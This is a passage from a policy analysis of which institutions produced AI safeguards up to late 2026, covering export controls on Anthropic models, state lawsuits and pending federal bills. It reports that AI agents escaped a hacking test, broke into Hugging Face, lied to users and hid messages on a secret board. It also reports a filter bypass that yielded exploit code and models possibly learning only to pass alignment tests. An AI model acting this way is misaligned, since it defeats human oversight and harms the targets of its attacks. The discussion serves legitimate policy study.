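Some of these entries are debatable. Companies ban scammers as well as hackers, so the stated purpose of the bans could go in either column. The fourth column lists limited access to Mythos Preview under present harm because software maintainers used the model to find flaws that ordinary criminals could also have exploited to steal data.

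Coding safeguards by effect is also biased. Nobody can observe a catastrophe that a safeguard prevented, so the visible effects are nearly always on smaller harms. Where a safeguard has no clear visible effect, we classify it in the table by its stated purpose.

The next table shows how often safeguards came from the kind of producer that the claim predicts. In the last row, each safeguard that reduces both catastrophic risks and present harms counts as half a safeguard in each category.

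| Way of coding | Catastrophic: from companies or frontier statutes | Present: from regulators or courts |
|---|---|---|
| By stated purpose | 6 of 7 | 3 of 5 |
| By main effect so far | 4 of 5 | 3 of 7 |
| By splitting credit | 4.5 of 5.5 | 3 of 6.5 |

The result for catastrophic risk barely changes. For present harms, the share of safeguards produced by regulators and courts falls from a majority to a minority, because companies produced all three of the shared safeguards. So the claim looks weaker on present harms when the count includes company measures that were aimed at something else.

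This second result depends on a single judgment about one company. Character.AI made its decision about minors under pressure from lawsuits and state investigations. Crediting the lawsuits instead of the company changes the present-harm figures to 4 of 5, 4 of 7 and 4 of 6.5, all majorities, which reverses the result.

### Do the two categories mislead?

Some writers think separating catastrophic risks from present harms is a mistake. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes a sudden disaster caused by a very powerful AI from an accumulation of smaller harms. In the second case, manipulation, surveillance, insecurity and economic disruption gradually weaken institutions until society can't recover from a shock it would once have survived. If that is right, measures against fraud or mass surveillance are also safeguards against catastrophe.

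This is plausible but hard to test, because nobody knows how much damage institutions can absorb or how much any one safeguard helps. Accepting it would also mean that almost anything that protects trust or privacy qualifies as a catastrophic-risk safeguard, which would make it hard to generalize about who produced them.

In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) argued that a similar division, between near-term and long-term AI problems, mixes up separate questions, such as how certain a harm is and how extreme it would be. AI-enabled hacking, for example, is already happening and could become much worse.

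Categories can also keep specialists apart. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) describes a divide between people who protect users of online platforms and people who work on responsible AI. The two groups use different terms and lists of harms and belong to separate organizations, which makes it harder for them to share tools. Both deal largely with present harms, so the divide between them and specialists in catastrophic risk may well be wider.

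The same paper discusses sorting risks by intent. A terrorist who gets help from a model would be grouped with a scammer, because both misuse it deliberately. This approach would also put biased hiring tools in the same category as runaway agents, since the builders usually meant no harm. Sorting by intent might be a better guide for engineers, who need different defenses against attackers and accidents, but legislators could not use it to identify which failures could kill thousands of people.

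Defenders of a separate category for catastrophic risk stress that people can't learn from some disasters after they happen. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Existential Risks* (2002) that trial and error does not work for a threat to humanity's survival, since there may be no second chance. Anderljung and colleagues (2023) applied similar reasoning to AI policy in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They wrote that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly and can be hard to contain once a model has been released or stolen, so some rules have to apply before release. Such rules differ from lawsuits, which usually start only after someone has been hurt.

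That is a good reason to keep the two categories when asking who acted and when, but some incidents fit neither. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, was neither a catastrophe nor a case of discrimination, fraud or harm to a child.

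## Which cases break the pattern?

The clearest exception to the common claim is a US export-control order from June 2026. The Commerce Department issued it under a law that predates all the AI models the order restricted, and Anthropic had to comply.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, a week after President Trump's executive order set up voluntary testing before release. Both use the same underlying model. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public with strong filters against misuse, and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work.

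Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing power, bypassed Fable 5's filters. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

The government and Anthropic disagree about how serious this was. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, called the result a working cyber weapon and said Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and already known. It later reported that every model it tested could produce the same exploit code, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. If so, blocking Fable 5 kept very little from attackers, but this evidence comes from Anthropic, which wanted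 the order lifted.

On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordering it to cut off access for all foreign nationals, wherever they lived, including its own employees. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic argued that a narrow bypass should not force the recall of a product with hundreds of millions of users. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a law that set out a fair and transparent process for doing so.

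On June 26, the department let approved organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The department lifted the order's remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models, and report malicious activity, according to Lutnick's letter as reported in Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026). Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the license requirement if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed, according to techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

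Anthropic promises more. It will give officials early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, assign staff to help them run tests, and provide computing power for government research. It also trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but interrupts more harmless programming work.

The Commerce Department produced the 18-day restriction, and Anthropic produced the new filter under extreme government pressure. The promises fall between a voluntary policy and a settlement, because the department can punish a breach but no court supervises them.

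### Was the order legal?

American export controls cover technology as well as goods. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) usually writes general rules, but it can also use an "is informed" letter to privately notify one company that it now needs a license. BIS had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Rozenshtein writes that the government had never before enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

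Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies two legal provisions that Lutnick cited. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows temporary controls on emerging technology. The other concerns military intelligence users in countries including China and Russia. Lutnick wrote that officials feared such users could obtain the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). But the order applied to citizens of every foreign country, including close allies.

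The main legal question is whether a company exports anything when its model answers a prompt. The user receives text but not the model's weights. The Harvard essay argues that this is probably not an export, because BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules and has held that potential access to technology is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law did not cover it.

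The government has two plausible replies. Access may give away some of the technology, because a foreign company can send a model huge numbers of questions and train a copy on the answers, a technique called distillation. Rozenshtein also suggests that some answers, such as instructions for building hacking tools, could themselves be controlled technology. That second argument would support limits on dangerous answers better than it supports a ban on all foreign users.

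No court decided the dispute. Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company, sued on June 23 but dropped its case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

Members of Congress also had trouble finding out how Commerce made its decision. In the *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026), two Democrats and two Republicans asked whether the department had tested competing models against the same standard, what Anthropic would have to do to restore access, and whether a general rule would follow. In July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that other departments had not reviewed the order and did not need to, S&P Global (2026) reported. He said the government had assessed the risk itself, and named CAISI, its AI testing institute, as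 the body that does such assessments. Yet according to Anthropic, CAISI found even the original safeguards on Fable 5 extraordinarily strong.

Some observers suspected a political motive. The Pentagon had tried to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" earlier in the year, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order. But the government also asked OpenAI that month to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, and OpenAI complied. Officials were therefore worried about more than Anthropic, even if they treated it more harshly.

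### Lawsuits over agents that escaped

State officials turned to consumer protection law after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. In August a coalition of attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records and to stop the tests that had led to the break-in until it could show they were under control, according to the Iowa Attorney General's Office. OpenAI could legally refuse this demand. Alabama then issued a subpoena to find out whether the company had violated the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act, according to its attorney general's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

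On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own courts. They coordinated the suits and share outside lawyers, and Bernard and Hendrix found large identical passages in the complaints. The states allege that OpenAI told the public its products were safe while ChatGPT encouraged paranoia, gave dangerous medical advice and coached people to kill themselves. They also accuse the company of creating rogue models that hacked other companies, lied to users and wrote themselves new instructions, according to the Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). One state called these models "cyberhacking agents", and Idaho alleged "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse".

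The states can combine such different dangers because their main accusation is deception. If OpenAI made false promises about safety, it may not matter legally whether the promises concerned teenagers or servers. But this theory also limits what the states can win, because a judge might order OpenAI to stop making misleading statements without telling it how to test its agents. Iowa's separate claim about the testing itself may help there. MLex (2026) reported that some observers think consumer protection law is a poor fit for accidents during internal tests of products that nobody could buy.

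California's suit against OpenAI may avoid that problem. Attorney General Rob Bonta filed it on November 16, centering it on the Hugging Face attack and accusing the company of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance, which means interfering with rights the whole community shares. Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). A nuisance claim can target the dangerous activity itself, so it could lead to an order about testing even if no consumer was misled.

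Bonta alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but publicly disclosed only 27 (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). He also accuses the company of answering subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found, and said it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

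Because the state did not think the break-in met SB 53's reporting threshold, Bonta relied on much older and broader laws to act against the kind of danger SB 53 was written for.

The FTC is also investigating AI companies, and confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and said it had made similar demands of people at other AI companies. According to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026), Anthropic warned that the investigation could change how the company designs its models.

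These are all still allegations or inquiries. By early December, no court in the state cases had ordered OpenAI to change anything, and the FTC had not announced a complaint against either company. Such cases can eventually produce safeguards. In August 2026, Meta reached an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state over teenagers' use of social media and agreed to stronger protections for children, almost three years after the first large group of state suits.

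### Companies that acted on present harms by choice

The claim also has exceptions on the other side. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii that guesses a person's sex from a photo. The worst of the three systems was wrong for 34.7% of darker-skinned women, while none was wrong for more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. All three companies released new versions within seven months. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from 20.8% to 1.5%. No regulator or judge had ordered the companies to improve their software, though the publicity had embarrassed them.

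Police can still harm people with more accurate software. In June 2020, during the protests over the police murder of George Floyd, IBM stopped offering general-purpose facial recognition, Amazon suspended police use of its product for a year, and Microsoft promised not to sell the technology to American police departments until a national law regulated it.

Amazon's decision had the largest effect because the company had police customers to lose, and in 2021 it extended the suspension indefinitely. Microsoft said it was not selling to police departments anyway. IBM's promise was narrower than it had sounded. In 2023 it won a British government contract to build a biometric system that included face matching, which IBM said was not the general-purpose technology it had given up. The halts limited the police much less than the sellers, because departments could still buy from other companies,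 including Clearview AI.

In April 2024, ten companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Stability AI, adopted principles to keep AI from producing child sexual abuse material. Thorn, a child-protection nonprofit, led the effort with the group All Tech Is Human. The companies promised to remove such material from training data, to test whether models can create it, and to keep checking after release. Researchers at Stanford had recently found links to suspected abuse images in LAION-5B, a public dataset used to train image generators.

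There is some evidence that companies kept the promise about training data. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that a US clearinghouse for reports of child exploitation received more than a million related to AI in 2025. Most came from Amazon, which found the material while checking data it had collected for training. But Amazon did not explain where the images came from, so the reports were of little use to investigators. Possessing such images was already a crime, so this is a weaker example of voluntary action than the facial recognition halts.

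A pledge applies only to the companies that sign it, and Elon Musk's xAI was not among the ten. Around the start of 2026, its chatbot Grok produced large numbers of sexualized images of real people, some of them apparently children. xAI restricted the feature after a public outcry, as regulators in several countries opened investigations.

The main voluntary measure against fakes is Content Credentials, a provenance standard from a coalition that Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded in 2021. A camera or AI tool attaches a signed record of how it made a file, and software can later check whether anyone has altered the file. OpenAI began adding these records to its images in 2024. However, screenshots don't include the record, and many websites delete it on upload. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded a marked AI video to eight platforms, and only YouTube gave viewers any sign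 that it was not real. So the standard changed how companies made images much more than it informed the public about them.

The 2024 elections accord lasted the shortest time, covering only that year's elections. At a security conference in Munich that February, 20 companies promised to detect and label deceptive AI content about candidates and voting, and to respond to it quickly. The accord did not require them to prove that they had complied. The harm it addressed is close to fraud, though the victims lose an informed vote rather than money. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT refused more than 250,000 requests for images of the American candidates in the month before the election. In March 2025, OpenAI began allowing ChatGPT to make images of adult public figures, with some exceptions.

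### Do the exceptions mark a new period?

The main compulsory actions under old law against frontier developers over catastrophic risks all date from June 2026 or later. One explanation is that regulators and plaintiffs need an incident to act on. A state attorney general could hardly have sued in 2023 over the possibility that an AI agent might break into a company. Once an agent had done so, officials had a victim, records to subpoena and public promises to compare with the facts. On this view, the split between the two kinds of safeguard held while catastrophic risks produced few incidents, and it may fade as they produce more.

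The lawsuits fit this explanation better than the export order does. Commerce acted a month before the Hugging Face break-in, in response to a report of what Fable 5 could be made to do, when no known attack had resulted. A security agency may therefore need only clear evidence of a dangerous ability to act, while a consumer protection case needs conduct that has already taken place.

The opposite reading is that officials improvised. Lutnick's letter applied to one company, was not based on any published standard, and stopped having direct effect after 18 days. The department could have written a lasting rule in November, when it issued new controls on advanced chips and on foreign companies' remote use of data centers. Instead, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it removed the control category for AI model weights, which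 it had said in 2025 it would not enforce. In December 2026, developers still had no published standard for what would lead the government to block a new model.

Even so, the order probably had some lasting effect. Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary testing process. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* predicted that such interventions would become more common as AI grows more powerful. But such a threat depends on who is in office and how they feel about the company, while a statute or court order stays in force until someone formally changes it.

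The improvisation reading is more convincing for now, because the only one of these actions that restricted a model did not create a general rule. That could change if a judge in the California case orders OpenAI to isolate and monitor its agents during tests. The court would then have used old law to create a lasting safeguard against loss of control, which the common claim implies does not happen.

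Safeguards against present harms are also increasingly required by law. The elections accord expired and OpenAI loosened its image rules, but California passed a law requiring watermarks on AI output.

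## Does the split follow from the powers that agencies and courts already had?

The Commerce Department had to interpret an export law broadly to restrict Fable 5, but the EEOC needed no such interpretation to sue a company whose software rejected older applicants. These cases suggest a simple explanation for the split, which is that existing laws and agencies covered present harms but not AI catastrophes.

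These are the main American laws behind the present-harm cases:

| Harm | Law | Who can enforce it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination in hiring | Title VII of the Civil Rights Act (1964) | EEOC and applicants | Back pay, up to $300,000 a person in other damages, court orders |
| Misuse of personal data, deceptive claims | Section 5 of the FTC Act (deception ban added in 1938) | FTC | Orders to stop or to delete data and models, usually no fine for a first violation |
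| Collecting children's data without a parent's consent | Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, or COPPA (1998) | FTC and state attorneys general | Fines, orders to delete data |
| Fraud and false claims about safety | State consumer protection acts (mostly 1960s and 1970s) | State attorneys general and, in most states, consumers | Refunds, fines, court orders |
| Scanning faces or fingerprints without consent | Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (2008) | Anyone whose data a company took | $1,000 or $5,000 in damages, court orders |
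| Calls that use a cloned voice | Telephone Consumer Protection Act (1991) | FCC and people who receive the calls | $500 to $1,500 a call, fines |

Most of these laws prohibit companies from doing certain things to people, whatever technology they use, so the laws covered AI as soon as companies began using it. Laws that require approval before a sale apply only to products that Congress has named, which include drugs, aircraft and nuclear reactors but not AI models.

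Criminal law covers some catastrophes. Making a biological weapon has been a federal crime since 1990, and breaking into computers since the 1980s. But these laws punish the attacker, usually only for acting knowingly or on purpose. They do not require developers to test their models, and they apply poorly to loss of control, because no person may have intended the harm.

### What can CAISI do?

No US agency can license a frontier model or order a developer to withhold one on general safety grounds. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has the most relevant expertise, but it is part of NIST, which writes standards and does not regulate companies. The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. Neither step required a vote in Congress.

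CAISI tests unreleased models by agreement with their developers. It signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* describes the tests as a partnership and mentions them alongside the voluntary White House commitments. CAISI could not penalize a developer for refusing to hand over a model or for releasing one after a bad result, though the export order against Anthropic may make refusing seem riskier.

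### Why do courts need an injury?

Two Supreme Court decisions explain why someone who fears a future AI disaster can rarely sue in federal court. In Clapper v. Amnesty International USA (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a law that let the government intercept foreigners' communications without individual warrants. They feared that the government would record their own calls with people abroad. The Court ruled that they lacked standing because their injury was not "certainly impending" and depended on guesses about whom officials would target and what judges would approve. Some of the plaintiffs had paid to travel to meet contacts in person, but the Court held that people cannot create standing by spending money to avoid a speculative harm.

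A lawsuit over a future AI-enabled pandemic would be even more speculative, because an attacker would have to choose the defendant's model, get past its filters, make a pathogen and release it, and the disease would then have to reach the plaintiff.

In TransUnion v. Ramirez (2021), the Supreme Court said that a serious and imminent risk of harm can justify asking for a court order to prevent it, but that risk alone does not justify damages. TransUnion, a credit bureau, had wrongly marked 8,185 people in its files as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other criminals. The 1,853 people whose reports it had sent to other businesses could claim damages. The other 6,332 could not, because their files had only put them at risk.

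The TransUnion decision also limits Congress's power to let people sue in federal court. A federal law had given all 8,185 people a right to sue, but the Court required a concrete harm as well. If Congress let anyone sue a developer for skipping a safety test, most plaintiffs would probably still lack standing in federal court.

These limits apply less to state courts and to governments that sue. State courts can set their own rules, as Illinois did for biometric privacy, and a government can enforce its laws without showing a personal injury. California can therefore sue a developer that breaks its own safety framework before anyone gets hurt, but the state had to pass SB 53 first.

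### Could negligence law have filled the gap?

Van der Merwe and colleagues argued in 2024 that negligence law already applied to frontier developers. A company owes reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably endanger, including people who have never used its products. In one of their examples, researchers ask a model to write a computer worm, which escapes the test environment and damages millions of machines. The Hugging Face break-in two years later also began with an escape from a hacking test, though it did much less damage.

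A developer could argue that a criminal who misused its model was to blame. Courts often accept this defense when the misuse was unforeseeable. But a company that has published a threshold for help with biological weapons will struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen such misuse. The defense might still succeed in some states, since some courts have refused to hold gun manufacturers liable even for foreseeable misuse.

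So the law did not ignore catastrophic risk, but before 2026 courts had few injuries of this kind to consider.

Negligence law is also a weak deterrent against the largest disasters, because a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing a $10 trillion disaster. The expected damage is $10 billion a year, but the company's own expected loss is at most $500 million. A $1 billion safety measure that removed the risk for a year would be well worth the cost to the public but not to the company's shareholders. Judges could weaken the incentive further, since they sometimes limit liability they consider enormous or hard to measure.

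Courts are slow as well. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that a final judgment can take years or decades and that most cases settle first, so judges have few chances to clarify what developers must do. The prospect of long, expensive litigation can make companies more careful, but the article concludes that regulation would probably be the better choice if a country could have only one of the two.

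### Does this explanation fit what agencies did?

If existing powers explain the split, officials should have acted on catastrophic risks wherever they had a suitable power. The export-control order against Anthropic supports this prediction. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) describes the order as a de facto licensing regime that officials improvised from powers "not designed with anything like frontier AI systems in mind". The DNA screening rules also support it, because the White House could already attach conditions to research grants.

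An earlier example is President Biden's October 2023 executive order, which used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industry and national defense, to make developers of the largest models report their safety tests to the government. The order did not restrict any model.

The timing of these actions is harder to explain. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, although the 1950 law was still available. The main export-control statute dates from 2018, but the Commerce Department did not use it to restrict access to a model until June 2026. In July 2023, seven companies made promises at the White House about safety testing, and from then on the FTC could have treated a broken promise as deception. It announced no such case, though it is not clear that any company plainly broke its promise at first.

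The same problem arises with present harms. In 2025 the EEOC stopped pursuing complaints based only on disparate impact, although Title VII did not change that year. Action therefore depended on officials choosing to use their legal powers as well as having them.

Existing powers work least well as an explanation for the agencies that deal with cyberattacks and biological weapons. These agencies relied mostly on voluntary schemes, but only partly because they lacked power over AI companies. The government buys AI systems and could have bought only from developers that submitted their models for testing. President Trump could not have created a full licensing system without Congress, but ruling one out in the June 2026 executive order was a policy choice.

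Regulators could act quickly on present harms because they already had the power to do so, and private lawsuits over future disasters are rare because plaintiffs must show an injury. Neither fact explains why officials left some of their powers unused for years, or why Congress did not create new ones.

### How would the bills of 2026 fill the gap?

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act on June 4. It would write CAISI into law, move it out of NIST and authorize $100 million a year for it. CAISI would also license private organizations to audit developers. Developers could face penalties of up to $1 million a day, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

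Bullock considered this draft the best federal proposal yet, mainly because it would let federal officials write detailed rules. A company can comply with SB 53 by publishing a vague framework, as Bullock says xAI has done, but under the draft the Commerce Department could set a minimum standard for these frameworks. Under the Illinois law, developers pay their own auditors, who may compete for business by being lenient. Federal rules could also address this weakness.

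Bullock still opposed passing the draft as written because it did not clearly require a developer to fix the problems an auditor found, and because its three-year ban on state laws about AI development was too broad. According to a document from Trahan's office cited by Roll Call, the ban would override part of California's watermarking law. A bill aimed largely at catastrophic risk could therefore have removed a safeguard against present harms.

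Obernolte, Trahan and their co-sponsors spent seven weeks revising the draft's Commerce Department provisions and narrowed its limits on state law, according to Capitol Releases. On July 23 they introduced the revised bill as the FRONTIER Act, which would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk".

According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only with a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order. The developer could then go to court. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day.

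Anthropic had none of these protections when it received its letter in June. The bill would make this procedure the only way for the federal government to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so officials could no longer use export controls for that purpose. But it would not require developers to get approval before releasing a model, and a model that posed a long-term danger but no imminent risk could stay on the market.

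The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would probably have covered the Hugging Face incident because, unlike SB 53, the bill would make loss of control reportable even if nobody dies or gets hurt. But its list of definitions does not explain what loss of control means, so developers and officials could disagree about which escapes count.

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports. It would preserve general laws, laws protecting minors and rules on how people use AI. It therefore threatens safeguards against present harms less than the June draft did.

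A separate House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would give emergency powers to the Department of Homeland Security. It would also require developers to keep the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their models, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026).

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were meanwhile negotiating their own bill. Rozen (2026) reports in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* that it would create a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that the Secretary of Commerce might be able to demand proof that a company was taking reasonable steps. The duty resembles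 negligence law, except that the government could act before an injury occurred. The government could also block some models, and Stan reports that a company could challenge the decision in federal court.

On September 16, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups urged the Senate to let the government, not companies, set binding safety standards, to require independent audits, and not to limit stronger state laws. By September 29 the Senate talks had stalled, according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 had reached a vote of the full House by mid-September. President Trump still opposed regulation, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

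Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released the newest House plan on November 19. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) presents the SAFE AI Act, which would require safety frameworks and incident reports and let the government stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, it would let states adopt stronger rules. The sponsors had published only an outline and were still seeking advice on the text. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

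## Why did developers write catastrophic-risk rules but contest liability for present harms?

AI companies wrote rules about pathogens and runaway agents although no law required them to, while some of the same companies fought lawsuits brought by families. Officials could act on present harms because they had legal powers, but that does not explain the companies' choices. One possible reason is that only the companies knew enough to write such rules. Another is that writing their own rules served their interests and accepting liability did not.

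### What could outsiders see?

Developers hold the models and the internal test results, and they employ many of the specialists who can interpret them. A government that wants to know whether an unreleased model could help someone make a virus has to ask the developer for access.

At a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, leading developers agreed to let governments test new models before release. Politico reported the following April that most had still not given Britain's AI safety institute that access. Later in 2024, the British and American institutes jointly tested new versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models before the public could use them.

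On May 5, 2026, CAISI, the American institute, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, CAISI can test models before and after release, and developers may provide versions with reduced safeguards or none. These versions are useful because a refusal to answer a dangerous question reveals little about what the model can do. CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments by then, and every major American developer was taking part, though none was required to (Tom's Hardware).

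These agreements give officials access to models, but not necessarily to the records of how a company trained them or why it decided to release them. The full texts are not public, so outsiders cannot tell how much time testers get or what a developer may withhold. Testing a nearly finished model is also too late to catch problems when they arise in training, which is when OpenAI's agents first used their secret message board.

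### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The nonprofit METR got a much closer look at Anthropic in 2026. Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It would instead let outside evaluators see the information and publish their conclusions. Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and workspace but kept the right to require redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

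METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29 to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They took no payment, interviewed about 15 employees, and saw internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models, as well as forecasts for a future model.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. The main public evidence was an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Anthropic's progress on the index had sped up by a factor of 1.9, but the factor was only 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR guessed that AI itself accounted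 for about 80% of the acceleration.

Readers cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details were confidential and might help rival developers move faster. The redactions covered estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks, and forecasts. METR could publish its main conclusions and a list of the kinds of evidence it had to leave out.

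Anthropic also controlled what METR could investigate, and midway through it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticized redactions. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

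Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, since describing a faster training method could help a less careful competitor. But the company's control over information had already affected what the public knew. In August, Anthropic put the acceleration below a factor of two in its public risk report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version, where it said the true figure was plausibly higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private figures.

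In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation and accepted the redactions as a condition of it, but suggested that Congress subpoena the company. A subpoena would test whether the secrecy is unavoidable, because Anthropic's redaction rights come from its arrangement with METR and would not bind Congress.

### Does expertise explain who made the decisions?

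Developers' knowledge explains part of the split, but outsiders contributed more than this explanation suggests. METR introduced the idea of a frontier safety policy. It now gives technical help to the European Union's AI Office and works with the UK institute. Governments also hired skilled researchers. The UK institute hired Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In 2024 the US institute hired Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who founded the organization that METR grew out of.

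These testers found problems that the companies had missed. In 2025 CAISI discovered two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a web browser. An attacker could have combined the flaws to take over the agent's session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on automated research and found that it did not adequately support its own conclusion, partly because the company had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and imprecise questions.

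Companies may also know less about loss of control than their access suggests. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but training may only have taught the models to do well on those tests. This reduces the companies' advantage over a regulator but also leaves the regulator with no proven standard to enforce.

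In other industries, a company can have the most expertise without having the final say. A drug company usually knows more about its new medicine than anyone in government, but the Food and Drug Administration decides whether the company may sell it. Workday knows far more about its hiring software than Derek Mobley or Judge Lin does, but Lin can still rule on whether the company broke the law. Companies had the same advantage in expertise over outsiders in both categories of harm, so expertise cannot explain why outsiders had the final say in only one. It better explains why developers wrote the technical details.

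### When does it pay to regulate yourself?

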